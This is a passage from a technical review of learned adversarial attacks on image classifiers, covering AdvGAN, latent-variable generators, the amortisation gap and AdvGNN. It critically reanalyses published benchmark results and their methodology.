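Xiao and colleagues found that AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, while FGSM took 0.06 seconds and the Carlini–Wagner attack took more than three hours. These times exclude training AdvGAN's generator. If training took one hour, AdvGAN's total time would fall below Carlini–Wagner's after about 330 images, but below FGSM's only after at least 60 million.

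AdvGAN uses the target network only during training, which Xiao and colleagues call a semi-white-box attack. They also adapted it to targets that return only their outputs, by training a surrogate to copy those outputs and then training the generator against the surrogate. With a fixed surrogate, the attack succeeded only 10.3% of the time against one CIFAR-10 network. Success rose to 78.5% when they alternated between updating the generator and retraining the surrogate on the generator's latest images.

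AdvGAN did much less well against defended networks. Xiao and colleagues built perturbations for an undefended network and tried them on adversarially trained versions of the same design. In 15 such tests, AdvGAN succeeded on between 5.6% and 29.5% of images. It beat FGSM and Carlini–Wagner in 14 of them, but all three attacks failed on most images. A third of the tests used networks defended with the stronger iterative training of Mądry and colleagues, although *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, objects that the defended networks had trained only on FGSM examples. The more important limitation is that every attack was designed for the undefended network, so the tests measure how well attacks transfer, not how well a generator does when trained against a robust target.

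### Many perturbations for one picture

The generators above give one output per picture, but the one trained by Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019) in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling* can give many. An encoder network takes the picture and outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution over short numerical codes. A decoder network then turns a code drawn at random from that distribution into a perturbation. The loss combines the margin (when it is positive), the ℓ2 distance between the original and perturbed pictures, and a term that keeps the distribution of codes from collapsing onto a single value.

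Bose and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 against a VGG16 classifier. It succeeded on 92% of the images used in training and 81% of new ones. A version without randomness reached 97% on the training images but only 67% on new ones. PGD and Carlini–Wagner succeeded on 100%. As with ATN, the generator is penalised for larger perturbations but has no fixed limit on their size, so the attacks are not being compared at equal norms.

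Random codes let the attacker try again when a perturbation fails. Bose and colleagues drew up to 100 more perturbations for each test image on which the first had failed, and succeeded on 71% of these images. That would raise the total success rate from 81% to about 94%, still with no gradient steps at attack time.

The method looked better on text, where gradient attacks are awkward because a word cannot change by a small amount. It fooled a classifier of film reviews on 71% of training reviews and 61% of new ones, changing at most 15% of the words. Bose and colleagues compare these rates with 32% for an FGSM attack and 36% for another gradient attack, DeepFool, both from an earlier study. Success fell to 9% on training reviews and 20% on new ones without a smooth approximation to the step that replaces each altered word vector with a real word.

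### A public test on a robust network

AdvGAN was also entered in a public contest to attack an adversarially trained network. For *mnist challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They published its design and training code but kept its weights secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test digits, and the organisers measured the network's accuracy on them, with lower accuracy meaning a stronger attack.

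These entries were transfer attacks. In October 2017 the organisers released the weights and stopped accepting transfer attacks. In November they opened a separate list for white-box attacks on the same network, which they kept up until May 2022. The table combines entries from both lists:

| Attack | Access | Accuracy left | Errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | white-box | 96.36% | 364 |
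| PGD on three surrogates | transfer | 93.54% | 646 |
| AdvGAN | transfer | 92.76% | 724 |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | white-box | 92.52% | 748 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | white-box | 89.62% | 1,038 |
| Guided Local Attack (2021) | white-box | 88.00% | 1,200 |

AdvGAN won the transfer contest. Without the network's weights, it came within 24 images of a full run of white-box PGD, but it was 3.1 percentage points behind PGD with 50 restarts and 4.8 behind the best white-box entry.

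These last comparisons are unfair because the attacks had different access to the network. The best transfer version of PGD left an accuracy of 93.54%. With the network's own gradients, PGD left 92.52% from one start and 89.62% from 50. These results suggest that better access, together with more restarts, lowered accuracy by a further one to four points. A benefit of the same size would be enough to close AdvGAN's gap to PGD with restarts. The comparisons are also uneven because the white-box list stayed open for more than four years after the transfer list had closed. The challenge therefore does not show that a generator is weaker than a gradient search on this network.

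Comparing only the transfer entries is fairer, but AdvGAN then leads PGD by just 78 images, and the two attacks were developed on different surrogates. Xiao and colleagues also report a test in which the attacks had equal access to the target. They trained AdvGAN directly against a second network, which the organisers had made public from the start. AdvGAN reduced the network's accuracy to 88.93%, Carlini–Wagner to 91.69% and PGD to 93.66%. PGD was probably not at its strongest. Increasing the number of starts from one to 50 lowered accuracy on the secret network by a further 2.9 points. A similar improvement on the public network would have brought PGD to about 90.8%, still behind AdvGAN.

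This is evidence that one-pass generators do not always do worse on robust networks, but it comes from only one kind of network. In later ℓ2 tests, standard gradient attacks also made a classifier from this challenge look much more robust than it was, so PGD may have been a weak baseline.

### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is one way to describe what a generator loses compared with a separate search for each input. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured it outside adversarial attacks, in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. A variational autoencoder generates pictures from short hidden codes, and for each real picture it also has to estimate which codes could have produced it. An encoder network makes this estimate in one pass, but a solver can instead optimise it for each picture. Cremer and colleagues did both and compared the scores.

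The total error has two parts. The approximation gap is the error that remains even after optimising for each picture, because the estimate has to take a simple form, such as a bell curve. The amortisation gap is the extra error from using the encoder. On digits, the amortisation gap was 1.34 nats (a unit of log-probability), about half of the total error. On small pictures of clothing it was 4.22 nats, or 58% of the total, and on a simplified CIFAR-10 it was 37.47 nats, or 72%. Part of the increase in nats comes from the later pictures containing more information, but the growing share suggests that the encoder itself did worse on harder data.

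The corresponding quantity for an attack with a fixed budget is

gap(x) = m(x + g(x)) − min m(x + δ),

where the minimum is over all δ within the budget. It measures how much lower a perfect search could have pushed the margin. The attack fails on an image that has an adversarial example whenever the gap is at least as large as the distance between the lowest possible margin and zero.

A small gap can therefore make an attack fail when the budget is barely large enough for one to succeed. In the linear example with two inputs, the lowest possible margin is 0.4 − 4ε. With a budget of 0.2, this minimum is −0.4, so a generator with a gap of 0.01 still reaches a margin of −0.39 and succeeds. With a budget of 0.101, the minimum is only −0.004, so the same gap leaves the margin at 0.006 and the attack fails, even though the generator is just as accurate as before.

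### Limited capacity

A generator uses one set of parameters for all pictures, so a small network cannot represent the best perturbations if they change in complicated ways from one picture to the next. Cremer and colleagues widened an encoder from 200 to 500 units per layer, which reduced the amortisation gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on clothing. In a more extreme test, an encoder with no hidden layers had a gap of 43.22 nats.

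The success of the early generators depended more on what they had to output, and how easily training could improve it, than on their number of parameters. The ATN that scored 0.0% on "volcano" had 233.7 million parameters. A design with only 3.4 million scored 0.2% when it produced a perturbation and 88.1% when it rebuilt the whole picture. Each of these ATNs also trained for only 6,400 steps.

*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder with too much capacity fits its training images but does worse on new ones. Cremer and colleagues also found that, on new images, their larger encoder gave clearly worse estimates than a model with a smaller encoder and a more flexible form of answer. Similarly, the version of Bose and colleagues' generator without randomness did better than the random version on training images but much worse on new ones.

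### Training on an average

A generator is trained to minimise the average loss over many pictures, and that average can be low even if the generator fails completely on a few of them. If 2% of the training pictures are hard, a parameter change that solves all of them but breaks 3% of the easy ones lowers the average success rate, so training does not favour it. A search that treats each picture separately avoids this trade-off.

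The loss function can make the problem worse or better. As with PGD, each picture's influence on training depends on how steeply its loss changes with the margin m. For cross-entropy with two classes, this slope is 1/(1 + eᵐ). It is 0.007 for a picture that the network still classifies correctly with a margin of 5, and 0.993 for one that the generator has already pushed to −5. The picture that already fools the network therefore influences training about 150 times as much as the one that doesn't.

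GAP's use of −log H reverses this. Taking the logarithm divides the slope by H, which gives 0.997 for the unsolved picture and 0.198 for the solved one, so the unsolved picture's slope is about five times as large. The attack losses of AdvGAN and the generator of Bose and colleagues stop at zero, so solved pictures contribute no slope through that term. These designs direct the training towards unsolved pictures, but all pictures still share the same parameters.

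One can instead run PGD on the training pictures and train the generator to reproduce the perturbations it finds. Amos calls this regression-based learning and warns that it can fail when a problem has several solutions. In the example with two brightness values, the perturbations (8, −8) and (−8, 8) both fool the network. A generator that minimises its average squared distance to the two returns their midpoint, (0, 0), which leaves the picture unchanged, with its margin of 5. Training on the loss avoids this because either perturbation is acceptable.

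However, training on the loss relies on the target's gradients. Amos hypothesises that this training works best where a gradient method could have solved each problem from scratch. If so, a network with masked gradients would obstruct the generator's training much as it obstructs PGD. Amos also allows for exceptions, where a model uses what it learned from other problems to get past a point at which a separate gradient search would fail. AdvGAN's result on the public challenge network might be such a case, but no experiment has isolated the reason for it.

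### No check at attack time

All of these generators are what Amos calls fully amortised, which means that they never evaluate the loss after training. They therefore lack the feedback that PGD gets from each new gradient, which it can use to correct an earlier mistake. If a generator's perturbation leaves the margin at 0.006, the method does not detect the failure, and rerunning a deterministic generator gives the same perturbation.

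Giving the generator more information in advance does not substitute for a search. Baluja and Fischer tried adding some of the target network's internal activations to the ATN's input. At the middle value of β, success changed from 84.1% to 81.4% for one design, from 77.7% to 78.9% for another and from 82.5% to 81.0% for the third. The activations came from the original picture, whereas a search uses the network's response to the altered one.

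Retrying helps even with a check as simple as that of Bose and colleagues, who run the target network on each new perturbation and stop when the label changes. Using gradients as well should help more. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) recommends optimising the answer for each example to reduce the amortisation gap, for instance by starting from the network's guess and refining it step by step. Amos calls models that use the loss while producing their answer semi-amortised, and notes that fully amortised models usually cannot match a standard solver when a problem demands accurate solutions. An attack with a budget barely above ε* demands that accuracy.

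Such checks require access to the target network, which removes some of the convenience that made generators attractive. Xiao and colleagues presented it as an advantage that AdvGAN doesn't need this access after training. A researcher testing a network can usually run the checks, but an attacker without access cannot.

### Unfamiliar inputs, networks and budgets

Training lowers the average loss only over the problems it includes. For an attacker, a problem is a picture, a network and a budget, and any of these can differ from those used in training.

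In the experiments of Bose and colleagues, the success rate fell moderately on new pictures, from 92% to 81%. Baluja and Fischer found a much larger drop on new networks. Their ATN succeeded 82.5% of the time against the digit classifier it had trained on, but 15.7% of the time against a classifier of the same design trained from different random starting weights. Against three other designs, its success rate was between 7.7% and 28.9%. Training one ATN against three classifiers at once raised its success rate on two unseen classifiers to between 34.7% and 70.2%, still below its rate on the ones it had trained on.

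A generator of this kind must be retrained for each new network, whereas PGD only has to compute new gradients. For its evaluation, *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) trained AdvGAN from scratch against each robust classifier and kept the version that attacked it best. This is a fairer test than reusing an old generator. Retraining is a particular problem during adversarial training, where the target network changes continually. Baluja and Fischer suggested replacing an ATN with a newly trained one whenever the old one stopped succeeding.

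An attacker can scale a perturbation down to fit a smaller budget, as GAP's formula does, but this keeps its shape. That is harmless for a linear network in ℓ∞, because the best perturbation has the same signs at every budget. In a nonlinear network, the best small perturbation may not be a scaled-down version of the best large one. The generator may also have trained with budgets large enough for imprecise perturbations to succeed.

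These causes need different remedies. A larger network may help with limited capacity but does not help with a new target, and more varied training data cannot replace checking the answer. The failure rate alone is not enough to identify the cause.

### An illustration: guessing a number

A generator's chance of success depends on both the accuracy of its guess and the size of the target. As a hypothetical example, suppose the answer to an attack problem is a single number, and the attack succeeds if the generator's guess falls in an interval of width w centred on that number. If the guess's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the chance of success is w/0.2, up to a maximum of 1.

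Sampling uniformly between −1 and 1 instead succeeds with a chance of w/2, as long as the whole interval lies in that range. A third option is to start from the guess and run a search that halves the error at each step, until it falls from at most 0.1 to w/2.

| Width w | One guess | One uniform sample | Halving steps needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 1% | 4 |
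| 0.002 | 1% | 0.1% | 7 |

The generator is equally accurate in every row, but its success rate falls from 100% to 1% as the intervals narrow, so it could look perfect or useless depending on the interval widths in the test set. The search needs only seven steps in the hardest row because each step doubles its precision.

In every row, the guess is ten times as likely to succeed as a uniform sample, so it is still informative when it fails. If an attacker can draw new guesses with independent errors and check each one, at least one of 100 guesses hits the narrowest interval 63% of the time, compared with about 10% for 100 uniform samples. Repeating a deterministic generator doesn't help, because its error stays the same.

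How much the guess helps depends on the search that follows it. Suppose the true answer is 0 and the halving search starts at a random point between −1 and 1 instead of at the guess. It then needs up to ten steps to reach the narrowest interval, so the guess saves only three. A good guess helps more when each step takes a lot of computation or when the search tends to get stuck. In the two-value example, the stuck PGD run did not reduce its error at all, and a better starting point would have let it succeed.

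The difference is larger for real perturbations, which have thousands of values. If just ten numbers with independent errors must each land in an interval of width 0.02, a single guess succeeds about once in ten billion tries, and a uniform sample about once in 10²⁰. A search that halves all ten errors at once still needs at most four steps.

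## AdvGNN: a graph network that guides the search

AdvGNN, proposed by Jaeckle and Kumar, moves through the permitted region in small steps, as PGD does, but uses a network that has learned from earlier attacks to set the direction of each step.

Jaeckle and Kumar based AdvGNN on the observation that PGD, Carlini–Wagner and similar attacks all pass information forward through the target network and then back. Calculus determines what these passes compute. AdvGNN adds a similar pair of passes with trainable parameters.

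### One node for every neuron

AdvGNN is a graph neural network (GNN), a network that passes lists of numbers between connected nodes of a graph. Its graph has the same structure as the target network, with a node for every input value and every neuron, and edges that carry the target's weights. The smallest network that Jaeckle and Kumar attacked has 3,072 input values, 3,172 hidden units and ten outputs, so its graph has 6,254 nodes.

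Each input node starts with five features: its current value, the sign of the gradient there, the lowest and highest values the budget allows, and a suggested value from a relaxed verification problem. Every other node starts with three: a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's value, and a number from the same relaxed problem.

The bounds cover every input within the budget. Suppose one input value can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.3 and 0.5. A hidden unit that subtracts the second from the first has a value between −0.1 and 0.3 before its ReLU, so it may be off or on. A unit that doubles the first value and subtracts the second has a value between 0.3 and 0.9, so it is on for every permitted input. For deeper layers, Jaeckle and Kumar calculate the bounds in two ways and keep the tighter result.

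The relaxed problem simplifies the units that may switch. In the first example, the true output y is 0 when the unit's value z is negative and equals z otherwise. The relaxation allows any y that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ 0.75(z + 0.1).

When z is 0, the true output is 0 but the relaxed output can be anything up to 0.075. This extra freedom makes the problem convex and therefore much easier to solve. It also means the lowest relaxed margin is never above the lowest true margin, so a verifier can prove that no adversarial example exists by showing that the lowest relaxed margin is positive.

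Jaeckle and Kumar instead use the relaxed problem to guide the search. They run a solver on it for 100 steps to find an input with a low relaxed margin, and this input provides the suggested value for each input node. The solver also keeps two copies of each hidden value, one as the output of a layer and one as the input to the next, and assigns a Lagrange multiplier to the difference between them. This multiplier is the remaining feature of the hidden nodes.

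These features address part of the complaint that ordinary attacks ignore structure, because the bounds show which units could switch anywhere within the budget. The bounds depend on the image and budget but not on the current point, so an attacker can compute them once per problem. Only the current value and the gradient sign change from step to step.

### From features to a step

A small trained network converts each node's features into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers. Input nodes use one such network and all other nodes share another. At this point an embedding reflects only its own node, so AdvGNN next exchanges information between layers. With μₖ for the embeddings in layer k, the forward pass computes

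μ′ₖ = relu( A₁μₖ + A₂(Wₖμₖ₋₁ + bias) + A₃ · average of neighbouring μₖ₋₁ ).

Wₖ contains the target's own weights, while A₁, A₂ and A₃ are trained matrices. The backward pass has the same form, with trained matrices B₁, B₂ and B₃, and collects information from the following layer:

μₖ = relu( B₁μ′ₖ + B₂Wᵀₖ₊₁(μ′ₖ₊₁ − bias) + B₃ · average of neighbouring μ′ₖ₊₁ ).

As an example, let each embedding be a single number. Two input nodes hold 1 and 2, and weights of 3 and −1 connect them to a hidden node that holds 0.5. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are all 1 and there is no bias, the forward pass changes the hidden node's embedding to 0.5 + (3 − 2) + 1.5 = 3. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0.5 and B₃ is 0, the backward pass then changes the input nodes' embeddings to 1 + 0.5 × 3 × 3 = 5.5 and 2 − 0.5 × 1 × 3 = 0.5. The two inputs receive different information because their weights differ.

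After one forward and one backward pass, every layer has influenced the input nodes. A last trained formula reduces each input node's embedding to one number, and together these numbers form a direction d. The attack then takes the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + αd ),

where α is 0.01 and Π is the same projection as in PGD. PGD moves every input value by the same amount before projection. The entries of d can have any size, so AdvGNN can move some values a long way and leave others almost unchanged.

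The trained matrices do not grow with the target network. They contain about 8,500 numbers in the configuration that Jaeckle and Kumar tested. Because they fit networks of other widths and depths, an attacker can train AdvGNN on one network and use it on another. Averaging over neighbours helps by keeping values at a similar scale when layers have more or fewer connections.

Each AdvGNN step still takes more arithmetic than a PGD step, because AdvGNN needs the ordinary gradient as a feature and its own passes then apply the target's weights to 32 numbers per neuron instead of one. Running time is a fairer measure here than the number of gradient computations, which leaves out this extra work.

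### Training on whole searches

Jaeckle and Kumar train AdvGNN on sequences of steps. From a random starting point, they let it take 40 steps and calculate

loss = γm(x₁) + γ²m(x₂) + … + γ⁴⁰m(x₄₀),

where m is the margin of the correct class over a chosen wrong class and the decay factor γ is 0.9. They add up this loss over the training images and over several starting points, and adjust the matrices to lower the total.

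The decay factor γ puts most of the weight on early progress. The first step counts 61 times as much as the last. The first ten steps carry 66% of the total weight, the next ten 23%, the ten after that 8% and the final ten 3%. With γ at 0.99, the first step would count only about 1.5 times as much as the last.

This can favour a search that fails. For example, one version of AdvGNN might reach a margin of 0.1 immediately and stay there for all 40 steps, while another has a margin of 0.3 for ten steps and −0.1 for the remaining 30, so it finds an adversarial example. With γ at 0.9, their losses are 0.89 and 1.46, so the version that never succeeds has the lower loss. Raising γ to 0.99 reverses the order, with losses of 3.28 and 0.51. Jaeckle and Kumar describe the choice of γ as a trade-off between early progress and the final result, but do not report results for other values.

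Unlike AdvGAN's attack loss, this loss keeps falling after the margin drops below zero. Lowering a margin from −1 to −2 reduces the loss by as much as lowering it from 1 to 0 at the same step.

The training set contained 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, each with its own wrong class and budget. All of them involved the smallest target network.

### Reproducing PGD

Jaeckle and Kumar prove that AdvGNN can reproduce FGSM and PGD exactly. An embedding of two numbers is enough. The first number copies the gradient's sign, the second copies its opposite, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A sign of 1 becomes (1, 0) and a sign of −1 becomes (0, 1). With A₁ and B₁ set to leave the embeddings unchanged and the other matrices set to zero, the passes have no effect. The output formula subtracts the second number from the first and recovers 1 or −1. One such step of size ε is FGSM, and repeated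 smaller steps are PGD. (The gradient here is that of the wrong class's score minus the correct one's, so following its sign lowers the margin.)

The proposition shows that PGD is one of the rules AdvGNN could learn, so AdvGNN's design does not force it to do worse than PGD per step. Training may still not find a better rule, and a better rule may not save time, because each AdvGNN step takes longer.

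The proposition does not cover momentum. MI-FGSM needs a running total of earlier gradients, but AdvGNN's features include only the current gradient, and it recomputes its embeddings from scratch at every step. This matters because the strongest baseline in the experiments used momentum.

### Budgets at the edge of PGD's reach

With a fixed budget, attacks perform the same on many test images, so Jaeckle and Kumar built a test set with a separate budget for each image. They used three small CIFAR-10 networks. "Base" has two layers of image filters followed by two fully connected layers. "Wide" has twice as many filters in each filter layer as Base, and 6,244 hidden units. "Deep" has two more filter layers than Base, and 6,756 hidden units.

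For every image a network classified correctly, they chose a wrong class at random and searched for the smallest budget at which PGD could reach it. They used a binary search that started with the range from 0 to 0.5 and narrowed it to less than 0.001 in nine rounds. At each budget, PGD had up to 20,000 random starts of 2,000 steps, or 40 million steps in total. This produced 641 cases for Base, 303 for Wide and 250 for Deep.

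To see why these cases are difficult, suppose one PGD start in 5,000 succeeds at a certain budget. A search with 20,000 starts would find an adversarial example 98% of the time, so the budget is likely to count as large enough, but an attacker with time for only 200 starts would succeed 4% of the time.

Jaeckle and Kumar state that every case has an adversarial example within its budget. Their published pseudocode does not guarantee this, because it records the last budget tested, and PGD may have failed at that budget. The actual code presumably keeps the lowest budget at which PGD succeeded. If it does not, some of the timeouts below could be cases that no attack can solve.

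In the main text, Jaeckle and Kumar say the networks were trained with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, but in an appendix they name a 2018 method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. Jaeckle's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, also names the Wong–Kolter method, so this version is probably correct. Wong–Kolter training lowers a provable upper bound on the loss, calculated from a relaxed version of the network, instead of the loss under an actual attack. AdvGNN also relies on a relaxation, so it may work unusually well on networks trained this way.

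Jaeckle identifies another problem with the test set. Following an earlier verification dataset, the set normalises each image (subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation) before applying the budget. The altered image can then fall outside the valid brightness range. If the standard deviation is 0.25, for example, a budget of 0.2 lets the attacker lower a black value from 0 to −0.05. Some of the attacks' solutions are therefore not valid images, but the attacks remain comparable because the same rule applied to all of them.

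Jaeckle produced corrected sets by applying the budget first and keeping every value in range. The sets have two levels of difficulty, with 250 cases per network at each level. One case takes about two hours on a single graphics processor, so all 1,500 would take roughly 3,000 hours. The AdvGNN experiments in the thesis use the older set for consistency with the verification data.

### The baselines

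Jaeckle and Kumar compared AdvGNN with PGD, Carlini–Wagner and a modified version of MI-FGSM, giving each attack 100 seconds per case. They tuned all three baselines on a separate set of 50 Base cases.

The original MI-FGSM found no adversarial examples in this tuning set at any setting. Jaeckle and Kumar suggest its step size is the reason. With T steps of size ε/T, an input value reaches the edge of the budget only if all its steps go in the same direction. With ten steps, one step in the wrong direction leaves the value at 80% of the budget. Their version, MI-FGSM+, starts at random points, restarts after failures and takes larger steps with projection. These changes made it the strongest baseline.

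Carlini–Wagner was poorly suited to the task. Even after tuning, the smallest perturbations it found on the tuning set exceeded the budgets by about 0.034 on average. The search had determined those budgets to within 0.001.

PGD's reported step size also appears inconsistent. Jaeckle and Kumar give it as 0.1 in the main text, but in their tuning results, 100 steps of that size failed on 98% of cases, while 100 steps of size 0.01 failed on 84%. PGD failed on 83% of cases in the final Base test, which suggests that the experiments used 0.01 and that the figure in the main text is an error.

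### Results on the three networks

The table gives the mean time per case and the share of cases in which the attack found no adversarial example within 100 seconds. The figures are averages over three runs, except for Carlini–Wagner, which has no random start.

| Attack | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.4 s, 83.0% | 80.4 s, 75.4% | 84.3 s, 80.5% |
| MI-FGSM+ | 40.4 s, 27.1% | 31.1 s, 20.5% | 60.6 s, 47.9% |
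| Carlini–Wagner | 97.4 s, 95.2% | 96.4 s, 93.7% | 99.3 s, 97.6% |
| AdvGNN | 13.5 s, 9.4% | 24.1 s, 18.5% | 51.7 s, 43.2% |

AdvGNN was the fastest method and had the fewest timeouts on every network. Its mean time was 67% lower than that of MI-FGSM+ on Base, the network it was trained on, but only 23% lower on Wide and 15% lower on Deep. It was not trained on Wide. For Deep, Jaeckle and Kumar first trained it for another 15 minutes on 300 images, whereas the baselines kept the settings chosen on Base.

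The headline claim of a more than 65% reduction in time holds against every baseline only on Base. Against PGD, the reduction was 85% on Base, 70% on Wide and 39% on Deep. Even against Carlini–Wagner, the reduction on Deep was only 48%.

The timeouts show a similar decline. Compared with MI-FGSM+, AdvGNN solved about 114 more of the 641 Base cases, six more of the 303 Wide cases and 12 more of the 250 Deep cases. This cut timeouts by 65% on Base and by 10% on both Wide and Deep.

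Mean times also depend heavily on the time limit, because each timeout counts as 100 seconds. For solved cases alone, the mean time on Base was about 4.5 seconds for AdvGNN and 18.2 for MI-FGSM+, on Wide 6.9 and 13.4, and on Deep 14.9 and 24.4. The two attacks didn't solve exactly the same cases, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that AdvGNN was still considerably faster on unfamiliar networks when it succeeded, but solved few cases that MI-FGSM+ could not.

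On all three networks, every run of AdvGNN beat every run of every baseline. The difference was small on the Wide network, where AdvGNN's worst run timed out on 57 cases and MI-FGSM+'s best run timed out on 60. Jaeckle and Kumar call the results statistically significant because the runs varied little. Repeated runs measure the effect of random starting points, but not how much the results would change with different images or a newly trained AdvGNN.

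### Adding a thousandth to the budget

Jaeckle and Kumar also made an easier test by adding 0.001 to every budget and reducing the time limit to 20 seconds:

| Attack | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.71 s, 15.0% | 2.48 s, 7.5% | 3.97 s, 10.1% |
| MI-FGSM+ | 1.29 s, 3.0% | 0.78 s, 1.0% | 1.58 s, 2.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.03 s, 69.1% | 15.98 s, 60.4% | 17.49 s, 76.0% |
| AdvGNN | 0.52 s, 0.05% | 0.60 s, 0.3% | 1.47 s, 0.9% |

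PGD's timeouts on Base fell from 83% to 15%, although it had only a fifth of the time. The original cases were therefore hard because their budgets were so close to the smallest at which PGD could succeed. On the ordinary brightness scale, a difference of 0.001 is about a quarter of one of the 255 levels, and it is probably less on these normalised images. Saving the altered picture as an ordinary image file rounds each value by up to half a level, which could easily undo an adversarial example that depends on such a small difference.

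AdvGNN again did best, but some of the percentages are based on very few images. Jaeckle and Kumar report that it reduced failures on Wide by more than 65%, from an average of three failures in 303 cases to one. The result for Base is better supported, since over three runs of 641 cases, AdvGNN failed once and MI-FGSM+ failed 57 times.

AdvGNN's time advantage over MI-FGSM+ was 60% on Base, 24% on Wide and 7% on Deep. Jaeckle and Kumar write that every AdvGNN run again beat every baseline run, which is true of the timeouts but not of the times. On Deep, two MI-FGSM+ runs averaged 1.46 and 1.57 seconds, while the slowest AdvGNN run averaged 1.60 seconds.

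### Learning or better information?

Unlike the baselines PGD and MI-FGSM+, AdvGNN has learned from earlier attacks and receives bounds and hints from the relaxed problem. An untrained attack might also benefit from these hints. For example, MI-FGSM+ could start at the input obtained from the relaxation.

To test the value of the hints, Jaeckle and Kumar replaced the 100-step solution of the relaxed problem with a quicker, less accurate calculation. On Base, the mean time rose from 13.5 to 19.8 seconds and the timeouts from 9.4% to 13.9%. This version still clearly beat MI-FGSM+, so the most accurate hints help AdvGNN but aren't essential. No experiment removed the hints altogether or gave them to an attack without learning, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement comes from training.

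AdvGNN's advantage is not confined to Wong–Kolter networks. Jaeckle and Kumar trained a network with Wide's layout by the method of Mądry and colleagues, adapted AdvGNN to it with further training, and ran 101 cases with a limit of 20 seconds. AdvGNN took 3.9 seconds on average and timed out on 13.6% of cases. MI-FGSM+ took 5.8 seconds and timed out on 22.5%, and PGD took 16.5 seconds and timed out on 78.2%. AdvGNN's lead over MI-FGSM+ is modest, at about nine more cases solved out of 101, and AdvGNN again had extra training on the target network.

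### Missing competitors

Jaeckle and Kumar argue that one-pass generators miss the smallest perturbations because their design ignores the step-by-step nature of successful attacks. The amortisation gap gives good reason to expect this, especially with budgets set to within 0.001. However, the experiments do not include a one-pass generator, so the claim that generators fail where adversarial examples are hard to find is untested here. Training an ATN or AdvGAN on the same 2,500 cases would have tested it directly.

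The comparison also omits AutoAttack, which had appeared the year before. Its targeted version of APGD would have suited the task, since each case specifies a wrong class to target. APGD adapts its step size during the search, while all the gradient-sign baselines used a fixed one. The tuning results suggest this could matter a lot. With 100 steps and a momentum factor of 0.5, changing MI-FGSM+'s step size from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced its timeouts from 64% to 31%. The experiments don't show whether AdvGNN would have kept its lead against an attack that adapts its step size.

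PGD's weak results partly reflect how Jaeckle and Kumar chose the cases. They reduced each budget until a very long PGD search stopped working, so a 100-second PGD run was likely to fail. The cases are not necessarily hard for other methods, because the search gives only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation ε*, and another attack might succeed comfortably at a smaller budget. MI-FGSM+ was not used to set the budgets, so it is a more informative baseline than PGD. AdvGNN also had the advantage of training on cases whose budgets came from PGD searches, so it could adapt to cases of that kind.

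### Costs outside the clock

The reported times cover only attacks on new cases. Jaeckle and Kumar do not report how long AdvGNN took to train. Before training, they also had to find budgets for the 2,500 training images, using as many as 900,000 PGD steps per image. On Base, AdvGNN saves about 27 seconds per case compared with MI-FGSM+. If finding the budgets and training took ten hours in total, an attacker would make up that time after about 1,340 cases of this difficulty.

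The only preparation time reported is the 15 minutes of extra training for Deep. Spread over the 250 test cases, this adds 3.6 seconds to each, which reduces AdvGNN's advantage over MI-FGSM+ from 15% to 9%. The extra training saves more time than it takes after about 100 cases, as long as the attacker already has an AdvGNN trained on another network.

Jaeckle and Kumar also don't state whether their reported times include computing the bounds and solving the relaxed problem. If they do, these calculations were quick on Base, where the whole attack averaged 0.52 seconds on the easier set. If not, the real times are longer by an unknown amount, which would matter most on easy cases. They acknowledge that more informative features take longer to compute, and suggest the quicker calculation for larger networks. Their largest target had fewer than 7,000 hidden units, so AdvGNN's speed on a modern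 image classifier remains untested. Jaeckle and Kumar have published the attack code, the trained GNNs, the target networks and the test set, so others could time these calculations.

### Learning from failed starts

Jaeckle and Kumar modelled their test set on the earlier verification dataset, in which Jingyue Lu and Kumar had given each image its own budget for the same three networks. Jaeckle and other members of the same Oxford group also supplied an international competition for verifiers with a benchmark of three CIFAR-10 networks and a separate budget for each image. As with the test set, they varied the budget because a single one made many cases either too easy to prove safe or full of adversarial examples.

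Jaeckle and three colleagues later reused the graph design in a different attack. They noticed that PGD discards all the information from a failed start before trying the next one. Their method first runs ordinary PGD. If that fails, a GNN uses information about the failed attempts to predict a narrower range for each input value, and PGD then searches only within these ranges.

For each input value, the GNN outputs a new lower limit and a width. If the old range is 0.40 to 0.60 and the GNN outputs 0.52 and 0.03, the new range is 0.52 to 0.55. Any new limit outside the old range is set to the nearest end of that range, so the new search stays within the budget.

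The method reduced the number of unsolved cases by over 70% compared with PGD and random restarts. Jaeckle also tested a similar GNN without the information from failed attempts, and it did not beat all the baselines. Because the two designs are otherwise similar, this comparison gives more direct evidence than the AdvGNN experiments do that learning from earlier attacks helps. However, if the narrower ranges exclude every adversarial example, PGD cannot succeed inside them no matter how long it runs.

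## Learning the update rule or the attack algorithm

AdvGNN, Jaeckle and Kumar's learned update rule, needs a graph with a node for every neuron in the target network. A much smaller rule can update each input value separately, using only the target's gradient. Other methods keep hand-written steps and search for the best complete attack algorithm against each defence (a network built or trained to resist attack).

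### A recurrent optimiser

PGD makes no use of earlier gradients, and momentum combines them by a fixed formula. A recurrent neural network can learn what to remember. It keeps a short list of numbers, called its hidden state, and revises the list at every step. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, used such a network, R, to direct the search:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + αgₜ ), where (gₜ, hₜ₊₁) = R(∇ₜ, hₜ)

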